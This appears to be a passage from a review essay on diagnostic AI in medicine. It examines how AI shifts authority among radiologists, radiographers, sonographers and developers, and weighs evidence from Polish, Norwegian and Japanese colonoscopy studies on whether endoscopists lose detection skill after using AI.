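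More recent papers treat both problems as unsolved. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, were still studying the machine's mistakes. Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, note that emergency residents read ECGs better with each year of training, but their accuracy varies between countries.

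### Two ways of checking

ECGs get more checking than Pap smears in one respect, because a doctor who over-reads an ECG sees the whole tracing, while no doctor looks at most normal smears. But a hospital that relies on over-reading may not know how well it works. The Swedish researchers had to search patients' records to discover that doctors had missed 36 errors. An American cytology laboratory, by contrast, must compile statistics on its disagreements every year and compare each reader with the laboratory as a whole.

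ECG readers also face nothing like the yearly slide test. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* notes that there is no established standard method for teaching ECG interpretation. In some hospitals, cardiologists later confirm or reject the emergency doctor's reading. This can catch a mistake, but the emergency doctor may already have acted on it.

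The difference probably comes more from history than from a judgement about risk. R. Marshall Austin, then president of the American Society of Cytopathology, told CAP Today that regulators included cytology in their testing rules because they thought of it as a laboratory test, like a blood count, rather than as a professional opinion. He knew of no serious attempt to extend such testing to the rest of pathology. Cytology had also been the subject of a newspaper scandal involving named laboratories and women who had died.

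None of this shows that cytology's safeguards work better. Deaths from cervical cancer in the United States fell by about 70 percent between 1947 and 1984, before the 1988 law, and screening is credited with much of the decline. Yearly smears could evidently save many lives even when laboratories were poorly regulated. The law let federal officials close ten dangerous laboratories between 1992 and 1994, but that was fewer than 1 percent of the total and doesn't show whether the rest improved. A patient with chest pain also can't wait a year for another ECG to correct a mistake, so the same error rate would matter more for ECGs than for smears.

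Decades of printed answers may have made doctors worse at reading ECGs, but low accuracy isn't evidence of decline unless we know what accuracy was before. The medical students who scored 42 percent were beginners, and beginners might have done just as badly in 1950. Tsai and colleagues showed that a wrong answer can mislead residents while it is in front of them, but not how years of such answers affect their unaided skill. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar doctors who had learned to read ECGs with the computer's interpretation covered up.

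## Who gains authority when AI supplies the interpretation?

Diagnostic AI produces a reading, as ECG machines have done for decades, whereas the CT scanners at Suburban and Urban produced pictures that somebody had to learn to read. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) similarly distinguishes laboratory analysers and monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, from AI, which supplies interpretations and risk estimates that feed directly into the clinician's thinking.

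The CT technologists became influential because running the scanner was difficult and they practised it every day. Diagnostic AI is usually easy to run. A technologist may only have to send it the image, so there is little operating knowledge to gain. The knowledge that matters is spread among several people. Suppose a program marks a patch on a chest X-ray as suspicious. The developer knows which images the program was trained on, and the hospital's data team, if it has one, may know how often such marks have been right. The technologist knows that the patient couldn't stand up straight. The radiologist can judge whether the patch looks like a tumour, and the family doctor may remember that a surgeon removed part of that lung ten years ago.

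There are three main views about who will gain authority. Many radiologists expect to make AI part of their specialty and keep control, as they did with MRI. *Reconfiguring work* (Aristidou, 2026) argues that tasks may move from radiologists to technologists and to clinicians outside radiology. Others, including some radiologists who work with AI, fear or hope that control will pass to the people who build the software and decide how a hospital uses it.

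### Radiologists who expect to stay in charge

Lombi and Rossero (2024), in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists*, interviewed 12 radiologists in Italian departments that were testing or using AI. Almost all of them thought their autonomy was safe, mainly because they still weighed the patient's history and signed the report. One compared AI to an automatic gearbox, which changes gears while you keep driving. Only one thought that AI reduced a radiologist's autonomy, and he considered this acceptable in exchange for fewer errors.

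The radiologists were more worried about other doctors. Some feared that a surgeon or lung specialist with an AI program would become a "DIY" diagnostician and stop waiting for the radiologist's report. They responded by stressing that interpretation takes medical knowledge as well as a good eye. They also hoped that skill with AI would raise their standing, as Burri found MRI scanners had done for radiologists.

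These were mostly predictions. Lombi and Rossero did the interviews in the second half of 2021, when much of the software was still on trial, and one radiologist said that none was yet in clinical use. Eleven of the 12 interviewees were men, and the recruiters had looked for experts on AI in radiology, so the group may have been keener on the technology than their colleagues.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but according to Knowable Magazine their numbers are growing, and forecasters expect a further rise of 26 percent or more over three decades. This growth is good evidence against replacement but weak evidence about authority, because a hospital could hire more radiologists to deal with more scans while leaving each of them less to decide.

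*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a field study of what radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital did when AI results conflicted with their own judgement. The radiologists were diagnosing breast cancer, diagnosing lung cancer, and estimating children's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. In all three departments, the AI tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgement without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

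Only the lung radiologists consistently used the AI results in their final judgements. They spent time on what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation", finding ways to relate the tool's results to their own knowledge. The radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI contributed little to their decisions.

The difference may depend partly on how much a tool's output gives the radiologist to check. If a tool marks a spot on a lung scan that she took for a blood vessel, she can scroll through the neighbouring slices and see whether the spot continues as a tube. If a tool puts a child's bone age at eleven and she had thought ten, she has only a number to compare with her own. Whichever explanation is right, radiologists in all three departments kept their authority. In two of them, though, they did so largely by leaving the AI out of their decisions, which defeats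 the purpose of buying it.

### A second reader who knows too much

Danish hospitals had gone further in giving AI a formal role. In 2022 and 2023, for *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch studied two hospitals, one for each of the only two AI programs then fully in use in Danish diagnostic radiology. Over twelve months they shadowed staff 20 times, for two to three hours each time, and held 24 interviews with 14 people. Galsgaard worked at the region's AI test centre, which helped to fund the study, but the results are not especially favourable to AI.

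One hospital used its AI program in breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) without seeing each other's opinion. For women whose mammograms looked low-risk, the AI replaced the first radiologist. If the second radiologist disagreed with the AI, another radiologist looked at the images. For women at medium or high risk, a radiologist still did the first reading and could use the AI as an aid.

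The new procedure made the second reading less independent. The screen displayed the name of the first reader, so a radiologist who saw the AI's name knew that the case was supposed to be low-risk. One radiologist, whom Galsgaard and Buch call Theta, reported checking the program's marks for errors instead of reading the images afresh. Theta still made the decision, but had become more likely to recall a woman for further tests when the program gave a middling score, even if Theta could see nothing wrong.

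The radiologists disagreed about whether to welcome this. Sigma considered the AI a much safer first reader than a junior radiologist. Tau often ignored it because it slowed the work down, and feared that radiologists would end up responsible for the program's decisions, each a mere "machinist" serving it. Two radiologists had overlooked a large cancer that the program had flagged, and the woman was lucky that they had recalled her for something else in the same breast. After this case, Eta rechecked every flag and spent much longer on each image.

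The head of the department insisted that responsibility was "always the doctor's and the doctor's alone", so the specialists had formally kept control. But 14 people are too few to show how common Theta's habits are, and nobody compared the radiologists' recall rates before and after the program arrived, so the evidence for its effect on decisions is self-reported.

### The radiographer delivers the diagnosis

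At the other Danish hospital, the AI graded osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. A radiographer took the X-ray and sent it to the program, which returned a severity grade, a written explanation and arrows on the image within 25 seconds. The radiographer then told the patient the result, which was a new task for radiographers. If the program found no osteoarthritis, the hospital booked an MRI scan within two hours. Patients had previously waited much longer for someone to read their images.

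Telling patients what an image shows was a striking change for radiographers, who traditionally don't do this. They weren't sure how to do it. One, called Alfa, didn't know whether to attribute the diagnosis to "we", to the radiologists or to the AI.

On Alfa's first day with the program, a more senior radiographer, Beta, looked at the images and disagreed with the program's diagnosis of osteoarthritis. Beta stopped Alfa from telling the patient and asked a senior radiologist, who agreed with Beta. The patient went for an MRI scan against the program's advice. Alfa had understood in training that the program read images as well as a senior radiologist, and now wondered whether radiographers were supposed to check it.

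Officially, radiographers decided what to do but did not assess the images, according to Beta, who also helped manage the project. In practice, Alfa began taking an extra look at each X-ray and comparing it with the program's explanation, and consulted a senior colleague about strong disagreements. Alfa enjoyed learning more about knees, but the extra work made each examination take longer.

The CT technologists at Suburban had some diagnostic knowledge but no recognised way to use it, whereas the Danish radiographers were asked to announce diagnoses before they knew enough to judge them. The radiographers gained a more prominent role with patients and a little discretion, because they had to decide when to call for help. They gained no formal authority, and if Alfa had followed the protocol strictly, they would only have read out the AI's diagnoses.

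British reporting radiographers are in a much stronger position, because they first trained to interpret the images and then obtained permission to report on them. A hospital could combine the two approaches by training radiographers to check AI readings. The Danish project team considered this, but the radiologist who suggested it quickly withdrew the idea because he or she thought it made little sense to ask radiographers to trust a system they constantly had to check.

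### What radiographers expect

Surveys suggest that radiographers are fairly hopeful about AI, but these surveys measure expectations rather than changes in authority. In a European survey by Cornacchione and colleagues from July to September 2025, 52 percent of radiographers agreed that AI would strengthen their professional role and 13 percent disagreed. They were more divided about jobs, with 36 percent expecting more opportunities and 29 percent expecting fewer.

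In *R-AI-diographers*, Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions of 322 radiographers and students in Britain in the summer of 2023. Eighty-one percent agreed that AI would assist radiographers but never replace them, and almost 89 percent thought that the quality of images and treatment would remain radiographers' responsibility. Yet 57 percent had never knowingly used AI, so most respondents were describing what they expected of it.

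Walsh and colleagues classed 61 percent of those who answered three questions about the longer term as fully optimistic. That figure is a bit generous, because they counted as optimistic the belief that radiographers' roles "may be quite different from today", which a radiographer who expects to be demoted could also hold.

Walsh and colleagues asked how radiographers' roles would change. In the written answers, 82 comments described better roles, such as specialist posts or testing AI systems, and 26 described a loss of status. One woman feared that people would see radiographers even more as "button pushers". In 61 comments, respondents expected more professional autonomy, while in 42 they expected radiographers to become dependent on the technology.

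Both outcomes can occur with the same program. At the Danish knee clinic, Alfa was learning to interpret X-rays, while the protocol treated Alfa as someone who relayed the program's results.

### Measuring a heart

In heart ultrasound, AI has begun to take over a task that technical staff were already doing. Cardiologists often want to know the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pumped out with each beat. In many American hospitals, a sonographer estimates it first, and a cardiologist corrects the estimate if necessary.

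*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) tested whether AI could make the first estimate of heart function. The researchers randomly assigned each of 3,495 stored heart scans to a sonographer or the AI. Cardiologists then reviewed the estimates without knowing their source, and changed them by more than five percentage points in 27.2 percent of the sonographers' cases and 16.8 percent of the AI's.

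Without blinding, cardiologists might have trusted a number too much or too little because they knew it came from a machine. Blinding doesn't entirely prevent anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. A cardiologist who leaves an estimate unchanged may have confirmed it or may have found nothing obviously wrong with it. But anchoring should have affected both groups, so it probably doesn't explain why the AI did better.

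In the trial, a machine took over one measurement from a technician, but the cardiologist still signed off. Sonographers also kept their greatest influence, choosing what to record, because human operators had made all the scans.

AI-guided ultrasound software also aims at that skill. It tells the operator how to move the probe and saves the picture when the view is good enough. Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use*, gave such a program to eight nurses who had never done ultrasound. Each nurse scanned 30 patients. A panel of cardiologists judged that nearly 99 percent of the scans were good enough to assess the size and overall function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

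If this works as well on an ordinary ward, a hospital could get a basic heart scan at night without calling a sonographer. Nurses would be able to do some scans that only sonographers do now, and cardiologists would still interpret the results. However, the scans were for limited purposes. A nurse following instructions may get a good view of the chamber but not realize that an odd shape beside it deserves a second look, whereas an experienced sonographer would.

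This evidence complicates the idea that technical staff gain from AI. Sonographers have more diagnostic knowledge than most technicians, so they have more to lose when a machine supplies some of it. The Danish radiographers previously had little part in diagnosis, so any role in it was a gain.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy goes further than any of these examples because no specialist reviews the result. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular checks. Normally an eye specialist or a trained grader examines the eye or photographs of it. With an autonomous system, a staff member at a general clinic takes the photographs and the software returns the result.

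The central evidence is a trial of 900 people with diabetes, paid for by the company that makes the system. Staff at primary care clinics took the photographs after a few hours' training. Sánchez reports that the system flagged 87.2 percent of the people with disease serious enough to need referral (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of the others (its specificity), compared with specialists' grading of more detailed images.

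Suppose that 1,000 people take the test and 200 of them have disease at that level. The system would correctly refer about 174 of them and miss 26, and it would also refer about 74 of the other 800. An eye specialist would see roughly 250 people instead of 1,000 and would quickly discover the false alarms. The other 750 would get a negative result and be told to come back in a year, but about one in thirty of them would have the disease.

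The retinopathy system, like an American cytotechnologist reading Pap smears, can give a final answer only when it finds nothing that needs referral. Those are also the cases where nobody is likely to notice a mistake. Cytology laboratories, however, have to recheck a tenth of their negative results.

The FDA authorised the system in 2018, the year the trial came out, and has since authorised competitors. American clinics have been able to bill for autonomous readings under a dedicated code since 2021. Retinopathy screening is therefore more than an experiment. Some formal authority has moved, because a machine's answer to one yes-or-no question about one disease can stand without a specialist's signature.

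The clinic's staff can now offer a test that used to need a specialist, but they can't confidently overrule its result because they don't know how to read the eye photographs. The family doctor gains speed and convenience, and remains responsible for acting on the referral. The company gains the most control over the result because it decides how the software reads an eye, within limits the regulator accepts.

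### The people who choose the settings

Control over an AI's settings is easy to overlook because nobody exercises it on a particular patient. For example, a screening program might give every mammogram a risk score, and a hospital might let the AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram when the score is below a cut-off. With one cut-off, 6,000 out of 10,000 women might have their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two, and with a slightly higher cut-off, 8,000 might. Whoever chooses between these cut-offs decides whether a second radiologist reads the mammograms of 2,000 women, without looking at any of the images.

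Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024), in *The AI of the beholder*, show how differently people in one field see such choices. They interviewed 40 people in English radiology, many linked to NHS breast screening. Sixteen were front-line practitioners, eight combined clinical work with management, and 16 were leaders of the field, mostly academics who also practised, as well as officers of professional bodies.

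The front-line staff tended to see AI as an antagonist. One said that when the program highlights something you missed, "it's in control of you". Another pointed out that readers had to interpret 5,000 mammograms a year to keep up their skills, and asked how they would reach that number if a machine took half. Staff also worried about who would be responsible if a human dismissed a cancer that the AI had flagged.

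The managers saw AI as a way to run the service despite staff shortages. They wanted it to do some of the reading and perhaps the booking, which would free staff for work that machines couldn't do. One wanted the NHS to order hospitals to use AI if it could deliver equal care, so that the egos of local staff couldn't get in the way. But some managers doubted that software could match the instinct that comes with years of practice. The leaders had the broadest ambitions, and hoped that AI would make radiology a more technological discipline with a wider scope.

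Scarbrough and colleagues sorted people by role before they analysed the interviews, so it's not too surprising that they found a separate outlook for each role. The interviews were also mostly about what AI might do. But the managers' enthusiasm suggests that AI could shift control within a profession without an outsider taking over. A radiologist who manages a department might gain power over colleagues who read images all day.

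Freidson described something similar in the 1980s. As Lombi and Rossero recount, he argued that individual doctors were losing autonomy to outside controls while the profession defended its collective autonomy, partly through doctors who became administrators. On that view, it matters a great deal whether a doctor or a software company chooses the cut-off, though it may feel much the same to the radiologist.

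The Danish knee clinic is an example of both. After the program's error on the first day, Beta asked the developer what had gone wrong, and the developer said the fault was probably technical. The project team was not convinced but had no better explanation. The team considered having a person validate every reading but realized this would cancel the savings. They kept the error quiet, told the radiographers they were working on a solution, and carried on as planned.

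That decision belonged to a small group of managers and senior staff, and it determined how much Alfa and the other radiographers knew about the program's failings. Beta later regretted intervening and wished the team had waited to see how the program did next time. Waiting had some merit, because one error proves little about a program's accuracy. But the radiographers were telling patients the results, and they had less information than anyone else on the staff.

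The developer's power had limits too, because it could not make the hospital keep the program, even though it could supply an explanation that nobody in the department could test. Galsgaard and Buch followed users and managers rather than the company, so their study can't show how much the developer influenced the original protocol.

### Has the signature moved?

Aristidou reports that by early 2026 regulators had cleared or approved more than a thousand AI tools for radiology, but that radiologists in most jurisdictions were still legally responsible for the accuracy of the diagnosis and for validating reports. She also says that long-term studies of AI in hospitals are rare. Her paper is a conceptual argument with no new fieldwork, so it is better evidence of what the law requires than of how radiologists use these tools in practice.

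AI has clearly changed who does the work more than who signs off on it. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent. At the Danish knee clinic, the head of the X-ray department relied on radiologists to review the images within two or three weeks. The radiologists kept their formal authority, but by the time they reviewed the images, a patient had long since heard the diagnosis and might already have had the MRI scan.

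A late review can still correct an error, and a delay of a few weeks may not matter much for a sore knee, but it would matter a great deal for a stroke. A rule that gives doctors the final say can therefore give them very different amounts of real control, depending on whether they review the result before or after anyone acts on it.

In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for clearly separating the work of AI from the work of radiologists, because the present mixture leaves doctors torn between distrusting the software and depending on it (announced in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, 2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes the arrangements they propose. AI could gather background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the images, or it could draft the report afterwards. In a more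 radical version, AI would handle some routine cases alone and pass the difficult ones to a radiologist.

The first two would leave formal authority with the radiologist. Letting AI handle routine cases alone would extend the retinopathy arrangement to radiology, and much would depend on who defined "routine". This would probably be harder to do safely than it sounds, because a retinopathy system checks for one disease, while a chest X-ray taken for a cough may show a broken rib, a tumour or an enlarged heart. A patient could be sent home because a program correctly found no pneumonia, yet still need a doctor.

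At the Danish breast clinic, the head of the department, a radiologist, decided which cases the AI would read. Half a year into the project, the head expected the AI to become the first reader for medium-risk and high-risk women too, though never to read alone. A year later, the head had restricted the AI to low-risk cases and kept the harder ones for junior radiologists, because they were losing the practice they needed.

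## Do clinicians lose diagnostic skill after working with AI?

The Danish breast clinic had not measured whether its junior radiologists were reading mammograms less well for lack of practice. Measuring this requires switching the AI off after clinicians have used it for a while and comparing their results with those from before they started using it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel, because doctors already record how often they find something abnormal.

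### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer but can usually be removed on the spot. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26 percent of adenomas.

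The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. A laboratory examines the tissue, so endoscopists can't raise their rate by removing harmless bumps. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25 percent.

The rate has two weaknesses as a measure of skill. An endoscopist who finds one adenoma and misses four gets the same credit as one who finds all five. The rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study described below, endoscopists found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 percent of younger patients, so a younger group would lower the rate even if nobody's skill had changed.

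The AI used in colonoscopy, a form of computer-aided detection, analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that it raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points, although many studies of ordinary practice have found no benefit. The endoscopist still steers the camera, and the software can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen.

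### A drop at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using this software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

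The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with detected adenomas per 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Budzyń and colleagues also compared the odds of finding an adenoma, which are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one, before and after the software arrived. Allowing for differences between endoscopists and for some differences between patients, they found that the odds afterward were 0.69 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Applied to the earlier detection rate of 28.4 percent, this odds ratio gives a rate of about 21.5 percent, and the interval covers rates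 from about 17 to 26 percent.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial. Once they had the software, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the date of the examination decided whether the endoscopist had its help. That allows a fairly clean comparison within the same months, when the detection rate was 25.3 percent on AI days and 22.4 percent on non-AI days. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The drop from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, however, comes from comparing unaided examinations in the autumn with unaided examinations in the winter, and nobody had randomly assigned patients to a season.

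The drop is harder to interpret because the endoscopists also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients on AI days than they had without AI in the autumn. If dependence on the AI were the only cause of the drop, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. Perhaps the winter patients had fewer adenomas. But the difference between the autumn rate and the rate on AI days was small enough to be chance, and the software may have only partly made up for endoscopists becoming less watchful.

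### Could the patients explain it?

The winter patients were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which should lower the detection rate. More of them were men (45 percent rather than 38), which should raise it. The statistical model adjusted for both, but it used only two age groups, split at 60, so it treated a man of 30 and a man of 59 as the same age. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients in each period had a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for that either.

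The centres had also started taking different patients. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. People who have waited months for a colonoscopy may well be less likely to have adenomas than people whose doctors wanted them seen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

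Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, raises similar doubts in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. She thinks some differences between the groups probably remain after the adjustments, and notes that it isn't clear whether every non-AI patient in the second period had been randomised to that group. She also points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. Endoscopists who hurried in the winter would have seen less, whether they hurried because they had come to expect the software's help or because they had more patients to see.

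The two centres with the highest rates in the autumn had the largest drops, with one falling 12 points from nearly 40 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, because a very high rate over three months is partly luck and is likely to be followed by a lower one. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others. It doesn't explain the overall drop well, because rates fell at all four centres and the researchers hadn't chosen them for high autumn rates.

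*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other results, neither of which showed a significant decline. The first, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but it wasn't statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients.

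The second result is a better objection because the average number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. If the endoscopists got worse, they may have missed only small growths, which matter less. But they found only about 90 advanced adenomas across both periods, so a fairly large change could have gone undetected.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

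If the drop was real, the endoscopists were probably paying less attention, since people with 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians who get used to the AI's support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had the software.

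Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation, "skill reallocation", in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing hidden stretches of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

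Reallocation may well happen, but the letter goes too far in claiming that the Polish study shows it happening already. Budzyń and colleagues recorded no improvement in anything the endoscopists did. Reallocation also wouldn't help a patient whose colonoscopy was done without AI.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised the problem of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. The study's detection rate didn't include them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, in their reply to the letters, agreed that any loss might be greater for these lesions because they take more effort to spot, but said this needed testing. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect was real. Omer Ahmad of University College London was less cautious in a comment in the same journal. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance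 May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, he wrote that the study provided "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

A real drop would also affect how we read earlier trials that compared colonoscopies with and without AI. If endoscopists who were used to the software had become careless when working without it, the trials would have exaggerated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this happened at least in part. Zhou replies that the idea is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the endoscopists in the non-AI group had used the software at all.

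### Norway: taking the AI away

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the software is removed altogether. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

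| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced endoscopists (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced endoscopists (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced endoscopists' detection rate hardly changed. The odds ratio comparing their last phase with their first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI, but their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

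The less experienced group's rise from 31.9 to 36.3 percent is weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because it nearly disappears after adjusting for who did each examination (odds ratio 1.03). Three of the group's seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had below-average rates in the first, so most of the last phase's examinations came from their stronger colleagues. There may even have been a small decline, because the odds ratio doesn't adjust for two changes in the patients that made polyps of this size more likely. Their median age was five years higher in the last phase than in the first, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease.

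The Norwegian result for experienced endoscopists doesn't refute the Polish one. From a starting rate of 28.3 percent, the Norwegian interval covers final rates of about 23 to 31 percent, so it is compatible with anything from a five-point loss to a two-point gain. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 and overlaps with the Norwegian one between 0.76 and 0.89, so a drop of two to five points would fit both studies.

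That comparison is rough because the studies counted different things. The Norwegian analysis counted polyps of at least 5 mm, and the endoscopists estimated the sizes by eye, using an instrument for scale. Because the analysis didn't use laboratory results, it included some polyps that weren't adenomas. It also excluded all adenomas under 5 mm, so if the Polish endoscopists were missing only adenomas that small, the Norwegian measure would not have detected the same problem.

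The studies also differed in timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided detection may suffer during a period of AI use and recover afterwards, in which case both studies could be right. But the Norwegian endoscopists did no unaided colonoscopies for the study during the AI phase, so it can't show whether their unaided detection declined during that time.

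Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of AI can't be separated from other changes over time. This is a serious problem for the less experienced group. On average, their last-phase examinations took place 17 months after their first-phase ones. Doctors early in their careers would normally improve with practice in that time, which could have cancelled out a loss of skill caused by AI. The problem is smaller for the experienced group, who went through the phases faster and had less left to learn.

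The experienced endoscopists also did no better with the AI than without it. If they mostly ignored its boxes (some found its sound signal annoying), they had little chance to become dependent on it. We may learn little from their results about clinicians who rely heavily on AI.

### Yokohama: three years with AI in half the rooms

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed endoscopists for much longer. A Yokohama hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and, from 2021 to 2023, divided patients equally between rooms with AI and rooms without. The researchers then matched similar patients from the two groups, leaving 4,712 in total. Fifty-three endoscopists did the examinations, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

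The researchers divided the endoscopists into strong detectors, with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25 percent before the AI arrived, and weak detectors, with a lower rate. They tracked both groups with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls after each examination depending on whether the result beats a target. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of the plotted total.

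Both groups improved with the AI on. In rooms without it, the strong detectors also improved, while the weak ones showed no significant change. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the strong detectors' improvement, because it would have lowered their rates. Neither group showed the decline that Budzyń and colleagues saw, although in Yokohama, as in Poland, the hospital was using AI for other patients at the same time. This is some evidence against the idea that unaided detection suffers whenever a hospital also uses AI, though a dip in the first few months might not be noticeable in three years of data.

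An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use of the software doesn't deskill endoscopists. The evidence is weaker than "robust" suggests, mainly because the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who had never used AI. Endoscopists with strong detection skills might have improved just as much over three years without it, or even more. The study also took place at one hospital, and its authors included developers of the AI system, as the editorial acknowledges. The editorial also states that the drop in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 endoscopists in that study were veterans.

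### Learning with AI from the start

Trainees can't lose a skill they haven't yet acquired, so never-skilling needs a different test. The test is to compare people who trained with AI to similar people who trained without it, when neither group is using AI. Pedersen and colleagues' less experienced group doesn't provide this test, because every member had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

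Orzeszko and colleagues compared six endoscopists at a single Polish centre, three who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They found serrated lesions in 12.5 percent of patients, compared with 7.1 percent for the others.

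This is the opposite of what never-skilling predicts. Orzeszko and colleagues think trainees may have learned to inspect the bowel thoroughly by checking the software's frequent alerts, including false ones. The AI-trained endoscopists did spend about a minute longer withdrawing the scope, though the researchers had no withdrawal time for 38 percent of examinations.

The study had 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, which limits what it can show about the effect of training. Orzeszko and colleagues give a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the difference in adenoma detection, but they calculated it as if each patient were separate evidence about the training. In an earlier study they cite, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. With that much variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points because one happened to include a more careful person.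 Even a result in which all three AI-trained endoscopists outperformed the other three would occur by chance one time in 20. The study also did not assign trainees randomly, and the two groups may have had different mentors.

The result may not apply to other kinds of AI either. The trainees in this study still did every colonoscopy themselves, and the software only added prompts. Never-skilling seems more likely when AI takes cases away, as it did with low-risk mammograms at the Danish clinic. A radiologist who sees few normal images during training may be slow to learn how much normal breasts vary.

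Pathologists have a similar worry. In The Pathologist's *Can We Keep Diagnostic Autonomy in an AI World?* (2026), Amal Asar, a consultant pathologist, says that trainees need to see a wide range of cases before they can practise independently. This is an experienced teacher's opinion, and it would be easy to test by comparing trainees who see every slide with trainees who see only the slides an AI selects.

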